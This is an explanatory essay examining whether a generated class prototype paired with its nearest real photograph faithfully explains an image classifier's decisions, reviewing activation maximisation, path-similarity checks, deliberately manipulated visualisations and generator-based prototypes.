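# Whether pairing a synthetic prototype with its nearest real image faithfully explains an image classifier

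## The paired explanation and what it must show to be faithful

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "espresso" or "frying pan". Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose settings come from training on labelled photographs, and nobody can tell from those settings why a given picture got its label. Researchers in explainable AI try to supply the reason, and one of their methods, the paired explanation, uses only pictures. It pairs a synthetic image of what a class "looks like" to the classifier (the generated prototype) with the real photograph that most resembles it (the nearest real image). A person then compares the two with the picture that the classifier labelled.

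The paired format appeals mostly because viewers need no mathematics to understand it, but it may not describe the classifier accurately. *Analysis of Explainers of Black Box Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (Buhrmester, Münch and Arens, 2019) describes a classifier that was meant to tell dogs from wolves but detected snow instead, because of the backgrounds in its training photographs. Showing a clear synthetic wolf beside a real one would have misled viewers by suggesting that the classifier relied on the animal's appearance.

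### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a photograph of a cup of espresso as a grid of numbers. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, commonly use images of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 150,528 numbers, which the network passes through a series of layers. Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes one ImageNet classifier, Inceptionv1, as having about ten layers of hundreds of neurons each, where every neuron responds more or less strongly to certain kinds of image patch. A neuron's activation is a single number that measures how strongly it responds to a given picture. In the espresso photograph, a neuron in an early layer might have a high activation at the curved rim of the cup, and one in a later layer might have a high activation at the brown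 foam.

At the end, the network combines the last layer's activations, usually as a weighted sum, into one raw score for each class, called a logit. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating images from networks, treats the logits as the evidence for each class. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the photograph gets a logit of 9 for "espresso", 7 for "cup" and 2 for "soup bowl", ignoring the other 997 classes. The probability of "espresso" is then e⁹ / (e⁹ + e⁷ + e²), or about 88%. "Cup" gets 12% and "soup bowl" gets less than a tenth of a percent, so the classifier returns "espresso".

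An explanation of this decision should identify the properties of the photograph that put the logit for "espresso" above the one for "cup". These properties may be unexpected. Serre Lab's *LENS Project*, a website that catalogues the visual features behind the decisions of the ImageNet classifier ResNet50, lists black coffee, foam and latte-art patterns for "espresso", but also a handle, which it marks as a bias. The handle is a good test for any explanation of this class because people don't need one to recognise an espresso, so they are unlikely to guess that the classifier uses it.

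### Building the pair

After the classifier labels the photograph "espresso", the next step is to produce a prototype for that class. The older method, activation maximisation, adjusts an image step by step to make the class score as high as possible. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls the result a prototype. Newer methods steer an existing image generator instead.

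The builder next chooses a collection of photographs to search, such as the classifier's training set, a separate test set, or only the pictures labeled "espresso". The builder also picks a similarity metric, a rule for scoring how alike two images are. Some metrics compare pixels, while others compare embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents images. The computer scores every photograph in the collection against the prototype and keeps the best match. The screen then shows the prototype and its match next to the photograph under discussion, and the viewer looks for similarities and differences.

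These choices affect what a viewer can learn. If the collection contains only espresso photographs, the nearest real image will be an espresso however strange the prototype is. A collection that also includes other classes might return a chocolate pudding, which would warn the viewer that the prototype may not represent espresso well.

The search also starts from the prototype, and is easily confused with the more common search that starts from the input. Call the input x, the prototype g, the collection D and the metric s. A paired explanation shows the photograph r in D with the highest s(g, r), whereas a method that looks for precedents shows the one with the highest s(x, r). *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis* (Stano, Benesova and Marták, 2020) searches from the input, using medical images. It summarises the activations at selected layers as a binary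 code for each image, then retrieves the labelled examples whose codes are closest to and furthest from the new case's code, so the examples depend on the patient.

The input does not appear in s(g, r). The prototype depends on the classifier and the class, and the real image depends on the prototype, so every photograph the classifier labels "espresso" gets the same pair, even a misclassified photograph of a bowl of soy sauce. A builder could generate several prototypes per class and rotate them, but the choice still wouldn't depend on the input. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes global explanations, which cover a model's overall logic, from local ones, which cover a single decision. The pair is a global explanation that people use to explain single decisions, so viewers have to work out anything specific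 to a photograph by comparing it with the pair themselves.

### Published relatives of the format

No published method seems to explain a classifier's decision with exactly this pair, a generated prototype and the photograph most similar to it. The format combines two older practices, synthetic class images and explanation by example. Buhrmester, Münch and Arens listed synthetic class images in 2019 among the standard uses of a network's gradients. Stano and colleagues used explanation by example, and *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) refined it by linking separate parts of a test image to particular training cases.

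Several tools use similar pairings. The LENS site has a page for each class showing its ten most important concepts. Each concept is illustrated by a generated image, and clicking on the image brings up crops of real photographs. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), which supplied the technique for generating these images, justifies their use on the grounds that they make concepts easier for people to interpret and lower the risk of confirmation bias. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* also combined synthetic images with real dataset examples to study individual neurons.

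*Feature Visualization* makes the best argument for showing both kinds of image. It argues that an optimised image separates what causes a neuron to respond from what merely tends to occur alongside the cause, while real examples show the range of things the neuron responds to. In one case, a single synthetic image suggested that a neuron responded to the tops of dogs' heads, but a more varied set of synthetic images suggested that it responded to fur texture. Real photographs broadly confirmed the second interpretation, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron.

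But those photographs, like the crops on the LENS site, were chosen because the network responded to them, not because they looked like the synthetic image. A search by overall resemblance to a picture of fur would return dogs and quite possibly never return the spoon. So the argument applies to the paired explanation only to the extent that the similarity metric approximates the network's own response.

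Other methods show synthetic images without the nearest real one. In *ProDG*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026) place the input photograph beside generated prototypes that illustrate parts of the network's last feature layer rather than whole classes. They retrieve no real images, arguing that hospitals and banks often cannot release their data and that crops from real pictures include irrelevant background. The interface in *Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics* shows a skin lesion with a map of influential regions, four synthetic lesions of the same predicted class and one synthetic lesion that the classifier assigns to a different class. The same-class images are meant to strengthen the user's confidence in the classifier's decision, and the other image is meant to challenge it.

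Some methods show only the real half of the pair. In *Bio-inspired Analysis of Deep Learning on Not-So-Big Data Using Data-Prototypes*, a prototype is a point in feature space that is never rendered as an image, and the reader sees the four training photographs closest to it. *ProtoVAE* (2022) treats a generated image and the nearest training photograph as alternative ways to show a prototype, and favours the generated image. Its example is a collection of house-number photographs, many of which contain neighbouring digits, so a photograph used to show the prototype of one digit can show other digits too. *VITAL* (2025) reverses the order by selecting real reference images first and then optimising a synthetic one until its features match theirs. *Explaining Image Classifications with Near Misses, Near Hits and Prototypes* (Herchenbach, Müller and colleagues, 2022) combines class prototypes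 with examples close to the input, some from the same class and some from another.

Researchers compute this pairing for other purposes. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) scores synthetic lesions against their nearest real image to choose training data. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) matches images recovered from a classifier to the training photographs they may have come from. It accepts a match above 0.4 on a standard structural similarity index, but calls this a rule of thumb and leaves open how to decide whether two images match. *Can Synthetic Images Serve as Effective and Efficient Class Prototypes?* (2025) classifies a photograph by giving it the label of the generated class image whose embedding fits it best. None of the three uses the pairing to explain another classifier's decision.

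### Faithful, plausible, useful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, the extent to which an explanation reflects how the model actually reached its output, from plausibility, the extent to which people find the explanation convincing. The paper is about language software, but the distinction is now widely used beyond that field. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration also make it in *Evaluating Explainability*, where they call faithfulness "fidelity" and add usefulness, the effect of an explanation on how well people do their task.

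A faithful explanation can look wrong to viewers. If a classifier labels images "wolf" when it detects snow, a faithful prototype of that class would be a picture of snow, which most viewers would take for a software fault. They would be happier with a picture of a wolf, even though it would misrepresent what the classifier detects.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its reading of a text by marking certain words as important. It marks random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking marks and distrust the rest, so their decisions improve, yet the marks have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer. The example is deliberately extreme, but any correlation between sensible-looking explanations and correct answers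 will help users. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained networks to recognise clothing pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. They planted shortcuts in the training images, such as a coloured square in the corner that went with the class up to 95% of the time, and then tried two kinds of correction. One pushed the network's heat-maps (maps of which pixels influence the output) towards the outline of the clothing. The other altered the training images, for instance by showing the clothing without its surroundings. Correcting the heat-maps raised their agreement with the outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised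 accuracy after the shortcut stopped working by at most 1.6 points. Altering the images raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Fidelity did not reliably rise with either the agreement or the accuracy.

These were artificial images and heat-maps, so the size of the gap may not carry over to pictures of prototypes, but the mechanism probably does. Pressure to make an explanation look right affects the explanation first, and that pressure is strong in a modern image generator, which has learned from millions of photographs what an espresso should look like.

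"Faithful" can describe how well a method preserves the classifier's predictions or how well its images explain them. Borycki and colleagues correctly describe their method as mathematically faithful to the classifier's predictions. They rotate the features in the last layer so that each channel more cleanly represents one visual concept, then undo the rotation in the weights that follow, so every logit stays the same. But this does not guarantee that the picture generated for a channel shows what activates that channel in real photographs, which is what a viewer wants to know.

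Consistency is another property that can be mistaken for faithfulness. Lago and colleagues ask that similar inputs get similar explanations, and they treat this as the first step towards a good explanation. A paired explanation meets this requirement whenever similar inputs get the same label, because every photograph with that label gets the same pair. Showing the same coffee advertisement with every "espresso" result would also meet it, so consistency doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful.

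Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be judged by degree. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. They think it is more productive to ask for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use. By that standard, a paired explanation might be faithful enough for the class "espresso" but not for "wolf".

### The argument in four premises

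A heat-map amounts to a claim about which parts of a picture matter, and anyone can test it by blanking out those parts and watching the score. Two pictures side by side amount to no claim at all until a viewer draws a conclusion from them. The conclusion people are supposed to draw is something like "the classifier called this an espresso because of these features". To get there from the pair, they need four premises:

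1. The generated prototype shows what the classifier responds to in real images.
2. The similarity metric finds a photograph that is like the prototype in the respects the classifier uses.
3. The likenesses and differences that a viewer can see are the ones that move the classifier's output.
4. Viewers read those likenesses and differences correctly.

A prototype may get its high score from a fine-grained pattern that no camera produces. The classifier does respond to that pattern, but no photograph of an espresso contains it, so what the viewer learns applies only to synthetic images. The generator may also draw a handle only because the cups in its training photographs had handles, even though handles don't affect this classifier's score. The viewer would then wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on them. In both cases the prototype is misleading, and even a perfect similarity metric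 would only find a real photograph that matches it well.

Even when the prototype is sound, the search for its nearest real image can return a misleading match. Suppose the classifier relies on a cup's handle, but the search metric depends mostly on colour and layout. The best match might be a cup seen from above, a brown disc on a white saucer with the handle out of view. A viewer would reasonably but wrongly infer that the classifier doesn't need the handle. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, point out that what looks similar to a person can differ from what a classifier has learned to treat as similar. The metric is a third measure of similarity, and it may not agree with either.

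Even a photograph that matches the prototype in the right respects will also match it in many others, such as the saucer, the wooden table, the angle and the light from the left. The display doesn't show which shared features raise the logit and which do nothing. *This part looks alike this* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2025) addresses this problem in tabular data, where prototypes often fail to direct people to the features that matter. Its method calculates how much each feature contributed to the model's output for the case and for its nearest prototype, multiplies the two contributions, and highlights the features with above-average products. For one apple in a fruit-quality dataset, it highlighted size, sweetness and ripeness out of seven listed properties. Unlike a table, a photograph has no list of properties to check, and some of what changes the output may be too faint to see. The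 comparison is part of the decision only when the classifier itself decides by comparing images with learned prototypes, as a prototype network does.

A pair could contain everything relevant and still mislead a viewer who expects black coffee, sees it and stops looking. The viewer might also notice the handle in all three pictures but dismiss it as something any cup would have.

All four premises must hold, so strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. If each held for nine decisions in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about 66% of decisions. That figure is only a rough guide to how quickly small doubts add up. The premises are unlikely to be independent, since a poor prototype spoils the search and gives viewers the wrong things to notice.

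The viewer's conclusion can be true even if the premises behind it fail. Most people would guess, without any explanation, that a classifier recognises espresso partly by the black coffee, and for the ResNet50 on the LENS site they would be right. A paired explanation that led them to the same answer would seem to work even if every premise failed. Distinguishing a faithful pair from a merely plausible one therefore requires cases where the classifier relies on something people do not expect, such as a handle or snow.

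## Prototypes made by maximising the classifier's output

The most direct way to make a prototype is to let the classifier's own score steer the drawing. Write h_c(x) for the logit that the classifier gives image x for class c. Activation maximisation looks for the image with the highest logit:

x* = argmaxₓ h_c(x)

In this basic form, the method uses no photographs and no image generator, so everything in the resulting image seems to come from the classifier. If the image for "espresso" contains a handle, the handle is presumably there because it raised the score. The first premise also requires that the features that raise the score in the synthetic image be the same ones that raise it in photographs.

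### Why the highest-scoring image looks like noise

A computer can't try every possible image, so it improves one gradually. It starts with random pixels and calculates the gradient, a list showing how much the logit would change if each of the 150,528 numbers in the image rose slightly. It then moves every number a little in the direction that raises the logit, and repeats:

x ← x + η ∂h_c(x)/∂x

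Here η is the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that this procedure searches for a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve but that may not be the best overall. Runs from different random starts can therefore produce different prototypes of the same class.

Without further constraints, the result usually looks like static, because tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the logit. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that raising any one of them by a full unit would change the logit by only 0.001, upwards for some and downwards for others. Moving every value by 0.02 in whichever direction raises the logit would barely alter the picture, but it would raise the logit by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.02, or about 3. In the earlier example, "espresso" beat "cup" by only 2. Drawing a handle would require changing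 thousands of neighbouring pixels together to form one particular shape, and nothing in the objective favours doing that. Photographs hardly ever contain static-like patterns, so the network never had to learn to ignore them during training.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) compares the artefacts this method produces to those in adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a classifier fail. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, attribute the artefacts to starting from a random image and not requiring the result to resemble a real one.

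### What regularisers do

Practitioners therefore subtract a penalty, called a regulariser, from the score:

x* = argmaxₓ [h_c(x) − λR(x)]

R(x) is large for images that look unnatural in some chosen way, and λ sets its weight. One common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 scores 0, while a row with values 0, 1, 0, 1 scores 3, so the penalty discourages static and favours smooth shapes. *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation with a penalty on large pixel values, and randomly shifts, rescales, rotates and crops the image at each step. Static loses its effect when the image moves because it depends on exact pixel positions, while a shape such as a handle remains recognisable. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) uses similar techniques to visualise features inside an image generator. It also blurs the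 gradient, heavily at first and less later, so that broad shapes form before fine details.

Another approach uses a Fourier transform to represent the image as a set of waves, each with a strength and a position (its phase). In photographs, broad waves tend to be strong and fine ones weak. MACO, the technique from *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, fixes the strengths at typical values and adjusts only the phases. This does not guarantee a natural image, because randomly shuffling a photograph's phases leaves every strength unchanged but turns the picture into a cloudy blur. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which uses MACO to help put a classifier's decisions into words, therefore goes too far when it says that MACO ensures the images stay within the natural distribution.

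*Back to the Baseline* (2025) also optimises waves to get more natural images, but its images are designed to give the classifier's last layer no usable features, so that they can serve as blank fillers when testing heat-maps. A more natural texture therefore doesn't show that a picture contains anything the classifier recognises.

Regularisers make the images readable, but they also make it harder to tell where the content came from. Suppose the classifier recognises espresso partly by a fine speckle in the foam. A total-variation penalty could smooth the speckle away and leave a readable image of a plain brown disc, and a viewer would conclude that the classifier responds to brown discs. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes prototypes for three ImageNet classifiers, reports that the prototypes were broadly stable across regularisation settings and easy to interpret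 in line with their classes. Both findings support the prototypes' plausibility, but neither shows that the classifiers use the same features in photographs.

### Comparing images layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proposed a test in *Don't trust your eyes*. If a generated cat shows what a network responds to in photographs of cats, it should activate roughly the same units as those photographs in every layer, not just the last. Their measure, path similarity, ranks a layer's activations by strength for each of two images and calculates the correlation between the rankings (Spearman's correlation). If three units respond 5, 2 and 0 to one image and 50, 9 and 1 to another, the order is the same and the correlation is 1. Unrelated rankings give a correlation of about 0.

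They applied the check to Inception-V1, using visualisations made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each, and compared them with correctly classified photographs. Comparing every pair of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years, so they used a sample of pairs. To make the layers comparable, they rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes.

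The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, which means that a visualisation of a class activated the network about as differently from photographs of that class as photographs of an unrelated class did. The score rose only in the last third, where some agreement is unavoidable because the optimisation targets the final layer. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues grant that a visualisation may reasonably differ from photographs in low-level details such as edges. But the two also differed in layers that respond to parts of objects, and Geirhos and colleagues concluded that such visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

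Ordinary unfamiliarity, which one reviewer suggested as an explanation, seems too weak to explain why the network responds so differently to synthetic images and ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with two other collections of photographs: ImageNet-V2, on which standard classifiers lose roughly 10–15% of their accuracy, and NINCO, which contains none of ImageNet's classes. Within each collection, photographs of the same class produced far more similar activations than visualisations paired with ImageNet photographs did, except in the last few layers. The test is indirect, though, because it compares unfamiliar photographs with each other and not with familiar ones.

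### A method designed to pass

An early version of that paper came out in 2023, and Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, responded the same year. They define a prototype as an image that maximises a class's logit while keeping the network's internal activations close to those that natural images produce. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Fill a 224-by-224 image with random colour values.
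2. Adjust the pixels until the logits are balanced, so that the classifier gives every class roughly the same probability and none has a head start.
3. Apply a random affine transform, which rescales the image to between 70% and 130% of its size, rotates it by up to 180 degrees and shifts it by up to half its width and height.
4. Calculate the loss, which combines the negative of the class logit with a high-frequency penalty on large differences between neighbouring pixels.
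5. Adjust the pixels to lower the loss, using a standard optimiser called Adam, and return to step 3. The optimisation runs for 512 steps.

Lucent, a software library that implements the method from *Feature Visualization*, served as the comparison. It adjusts the waves that make up an image instead of the pixels, and has no high-frequency penalty. For ResNet-18's class "mosquito net", the average path similarity was 0.61 for the new prototype and 0.33 for Lucent's. It was 0.53 and 0.22 for "Alaskan malamute", and 0.54 and 0.31 for "flute".

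The main test covered 11 random ImageNet classes and two networks. For each class, Tagade and Rumbelow averaged the activations of 100 photographs and measured how closely different images matched that average:

| Image compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated prototype | 0.54 ± 0.06 | 0.56 ± 0.07 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.05 |
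| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0.40 ± 0.06 |

On average, the prototypes matched the class better than its own photographs did, but not in every layer. *Prototype Generation* formally claims that a prototype should be closer to the average than any photograph in every layer. The prototypes were closer than the typical photograph in 38 of ResNet-18's 67 layers (57%) and 147 of InceptionV1's 224 (66%). By a second measure, which adds up the absolute differences between activations instead of comparing ranks, the prototypes were closer in 82% of ResNet-18's layers and 67% of InceptionV1's.

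These results are much better than those Geirhos and colleagues obtained for the older method, but the two tests differ. Geirhos and colleagues compared pairs of images, whereas Tagade and Rumbelow compared each image with an average, which favours generic images. One espresso photograph may show marble and a spoon, and another a wooden table and a biscuit. These details put each photograph some distance from the average. An image with no such details could be closer to the average than either photograph without revealing more about the classifier.

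The scores are also close together. On ResNet-18, a completely different class scores only 0.09 below the right one, and the raw values for prototypes, same-class photographs and other photographs stay close for most of the network before separating near the end. The rescaling used by Geirhos and colleagues turns the prototype's average of 0.54 into about 1.4, which makes its lead of 0.04 look much larger.

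A more serious problem is that Tagade and Rumbelow used path similarity both to choose the random transforms and to judge the finished method. They tried 125 combinations of scaling, rotation and shifting on the class "goldfish" in ResNet-18, and kept the one that gave the highest path similarity to goldfish photographs. Goldfish wasn't among the 11 test classes, and the chosen settings also worked on InceptionV1, so the scores don't depend on that one class. But Lucent's settings weren't tuned this way, and the tuning would also have favoured any shortcut that raises path similarity without making prototypes more faithful.

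The tuning also suggests that path similarity barely distinguishes between prototypes. The five best combinations of settings scored between 0.560 and 0.564, although their maximum rotation ranged from 30 to 180 degrees. Tagade and Rumbelow say that these settings change how a prototype looks, so visibly different prototypes can have almost the same score. They also warn that careless regularisation can produce attractive images with little information about what the model learned. They offer path similarity as the safeguard, but scores this close can't do much to identify the faithful prototype.

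### Why passing is not enough

Geirhos and colleagues present their check as necessary but not sufficient, so a visualisation that passes may still mislead. In their example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit that appears to detect cows responds to the grass. A visualisation showing a realistic cow on grass would pass the check because it would activate the network much as the photographs do, yet viewers would believe the unit detects cows.

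The check has this gap because it counts every activation, including those that don't affect the class score. A wooden table under an espresso cup activates many units. If most espresso photographs include a table, a prototype with a table will probably score higher on the check than one without, even if the table doesn't affect the logit. Real photographs pass the check by definition, but a randomly chosen espresso photograph wouldn't explain what the classifier uses.

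High path similarity therefore rules out one way the first premise could fail, in which a prototype gets its score from patterns that no photograph contains. It doesn't show which parts of the prototype produced the score. Tagade and Rumbelow provide more direct evidence by using prototypes for "academic gown" and "mortarboard" to predict errors on new photographs.

### Networks built to mislead

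Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations display almost anything. Suppose that one unit, F, responds to feathers and another, D, to doughnuts. They add a small detector, E, that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for visualisations, and connect all three to a new unit, A:

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k)

Here k is a large constant, say 100. For a photograph of a feather, with F = 8, D = 1 and E = 1, the first term is max(0, 1 − 100), which is 0, and the second is max(0, 8 + 100 − 100), which is 8. On photographs, A therefore equals F, the output of the feather unit. During a visualisation E is 0, so the first term equals D and the second is 0. Maximising A therefore produces a picture of a doughnut, although A does not respond to doughnuts in any photograph.

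The trick works because the detector can easily recognise a visualisation at every stage, from random noise to the final image. It identified 99.49% of test images correctly. When Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in Inception-V1's last layer a false visualisation, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could make the units' visualisations show the *Mona Lisa* in the same way.

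Another version needs no detector. Visualisations usually activate units much more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added components that activate only above a threshold photographs don't reach. During maximisation, these components determine the resulting picture. In a ResNet-50, all 512 units in one layer then produced nearly identical pictures, while the network's accuracy did not change. The method also worked on a network trained to resist adversarial examples, lowering its accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points.

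These networks were deliberately sabotaged, and nothing suggests that ordinary training produces anything like them. In practice, they matter mainly to an auditor inspecting somebody else's model. They bear on the first premise because they show that a network's behaviour on the inputs that maximise its output can be completely separate from its behaviour on photographs. Maximising the output doesn't guarantee a connection between the two, so any connection depends on the particular network. Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that their method does not address this kind of manipulation.

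### What a maximum reveals

The theorems in *Don't trust your eyes* support the same point without assuming that anyone has tampered with the classifier. They treat the output under study as a function f that gives every image a number between 0 and 1. The user learns which images have the highest and lowest outputs and what those outputs are, which is more than a single prototype shows. The user must then predict f for other images.

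If foam covers a share x of a cup's surface, one classifier might give the cup a score of x and another a score of x¹⁰. Both scores rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so activation maximisation would return the same picture for both classifiers, a cup completely covered in foam. At x = 0.8, however, the first classifier gives 0.8 and the second about 0.11, and at x = 0.5 they give 0.5 and about 0.001. A viewer would correctly conclude from the prototype that foam raises the score, but could not tell that the second classifier barely responds to an ordinary amount of foam.

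A user who guesses the midpoint between the lowest and highest outputs is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the extremes guarantees a smaller error. The proof uses two functions with the same extremes. One stays at its minimum until halfway between the two extreme images and then climbs, while the other reaches its maximum by the halfway point and stays there. The two functions differ by the full range at the halfway point, so any single prediction there is wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

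A second theorem is that the extremes do not even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's output is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The foam classifiers illustrate this too, since 0.8 is closer to 1 and 0.11 is closer to 0. Knowing that the function only rises or only falls doesn't help. The guarantees hold only under very strong assumptions, such as that the function is a straight line in one variable.

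These worst-case results show that for every function there is another with the same extremes that would fool the user. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces such functions, but point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn easily. They also looked for signs that simpler units are easier to interpret. Across 84 units in Inception-V1, people did somewhat better with units for which the optimisation began in a nearly straight line (a correlation of −0.36 between the bend in the path and people's scores). A broader measure of straightness showed no relationship, so the evidence is weak.

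Tagade and Rumbelow reply that every method of evaluation has this weakness. Two classifiers can agree on every image in a test set and still differ on some future one, and nobody concludes that test sets are useless. They recommend prototypes as a complement to accuracy figures and not as "a magic bullet". They are right that no finite amount of evidence determines an arbitrary function. But if 10,000 test photographs are drawn at random from the same source as future ones, accuracy on the test will usually be within about one percentage point of accuracy in use. The highest-scoring image is a single point, chosen because it is extreme, and no comparable calculation connects it to ordinary photographs.

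### From maximising to matching

Much recent work still uses maximisation but changes what is maximised. *SALVE* and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* both maximise features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a long list of features, most of them inactive for any given image. Such a feature may correspond to a clearer concept than a single unit does, but it is still a function of the image, so the theorems also apply to it.

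*VITAL* (2025) replaces maximisation with matching. It records the activations of 50 random training photographs of a class at several layers, then adjusts a synthetic image until its activations have a similar distribution. For each channel (a set of units that respond to the same pattern at different positions), it sorts the real and synthetic activations by size and compares them in order. Suppose a channel responds to handles, and its four sorted values in a typical photograph are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.9. A maximised image might fill the picture with handles and produce 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The optimisation would tend to remove the extra handles to reduce the mismatch in the low values.

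Sorting discards the positions of the activations, so the method can put the right parts in the wrong places. *VITAL* reports trouble with complex scenes such as ambulances and with the local detail of a Persian cat. Its images are still much more recognisable than MACO's. The table shows how often each network assigned an image to the intended class, and how often CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, did the same. The last column gives CLIP's accuracy on real photographs that the network under study had classified correctly.

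| Network | MACO, same network | *VITAL*, same network | MACO, CLIP | *VITAL*, CLIP | Photographs, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.4% | 99.9% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 66.1% | 100.0% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 9.2% | 99.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.3% | 99.8% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.9% | 89.6% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

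Although MACO maximises the class logit, seven in ten of its images end up in the wrong class on ResNet50, the network behind the LENS site. One likely reason is that raising one logit doesn't hold the others down. MACO's image of a Maltese dog got a probability of 41% for "silky terrier" and 20% for "coral reef". MACO also optimises random crops, so the whole image may score differently from its parts. The comparison comes from *VITAL*'s developers, who chose the settings, but they also tried a larger version of MACO's images. They found those easier for people to read, yet ResNet50 put only 2.1% of them in the right class.

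A correct label is only a minimum requirement, since an image that looks like static can get one too. DeepInversion, an older method that combines the class score with statistics stored in the network, produced images that DenseNet121 always classified correctly but CLIP recognised only 10% of the time. *VITAL* does well on both tests, which rules out the cruder failures. But CLIP's score measures how recognisable an image is, not what the target network uses to classify it. On ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised *VITAL*'s images more often than real photographs.

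*VITAL* doesn't report the layer-by-layer check that Geirhos and colleagues recommend for every new method. The closest it comes is a map of activations in the second-to-last layer for five dog breeds. On this map, *VITAL*'s images fall in the middle of the right clusters of photographs, while those of the standard wave-based method collapse to a single point far from all of them. *VITAL* matches activations at several layers by design, so it would probably do well on the full check, but a good score would prove little for the same reason. Matching might protect better against components with very high thresholds, because it doesn't push activations far beyond their natural range, but nobody seems to have tested this.

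The cow-on-grass problem remains, and matching may make it worse. If most of the 50 espresso photographs show a wooden table, the target distribution includes the activations that tables cause, whether or not they affect the logit. *VITAL* can partly remedy this by weighting each activation by its relevance to the class score. It estimates relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the score back through the network and divides the credit among the units. For the mushroom class "agaric", the unweighted image showed the whole mushroom, while the weighted one kept only the cap and the colour of its spore print. *VITAL* describes this as a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness to the model's reasoning, and its standard class images are unweighted. A viewer of the standard agaric prototype would reasonably assume that the stem affects the class score. The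 weighted version would avoid that mistake only if the relevance estimates are accurate.

The reference photographs also affect the image. *VITAL* tested this by contaminating ResNet50's reference sets with photographs from other classes. With 20 such photographs, CLIP's recognition of the resulting images fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, but ResNet50 still put 99.9% of them in the intended class. Anyone who used ResNet50's own label to check the prototypes would therefore have accepted nearly all of the contaminated ones, even though they had changed enough for another network to recognise fewer of them.

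## Prototypes made with an image generator

An image generator offers another way to keep static out of a prototype. Penalties only discourage unnatural images, whereas a generator limits the search to pictures it can produce, and those mostly look like photographs. Write G for the generator and z for its code, the list of numbers it turns into a picture. The builder adjusts the code instead of the pixels:

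z* = argmax_z h_c(G(z))

The classifier's score still guides the search, but the generator now produces the whole image. The gradient contains no information about details that don't affect the score, so the generator fills them in with whatever is typical, such as a handle on the espresso cup.

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) uses a generator that rebuilds ImageNet photographs from the activations of a classifier called CaffeNet. It makes the same argument for synthetic images as *Feature Visualization*, using the example of grass in a picture made for a "lawn mower" neuron. The argument is weaker when the generator has learned from photographs of lawn mowers, because the codes that produce a mower may also produce a lawn.

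The classifier does influence the prototypes somewhat. When Nguyen and colleagues applied the same generator to a network that sorts photographs into 205 types of places, they got recognisable scenes. But the pictures were worse for networks whose designs were less like CaffeNet's, so a poor prototype may only mean that the generator and the classifier are badly matched. Nguyen and colleagues also chose their settings by picture quality, and found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a neuron and how recognisable it was.

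### Starting from a class name

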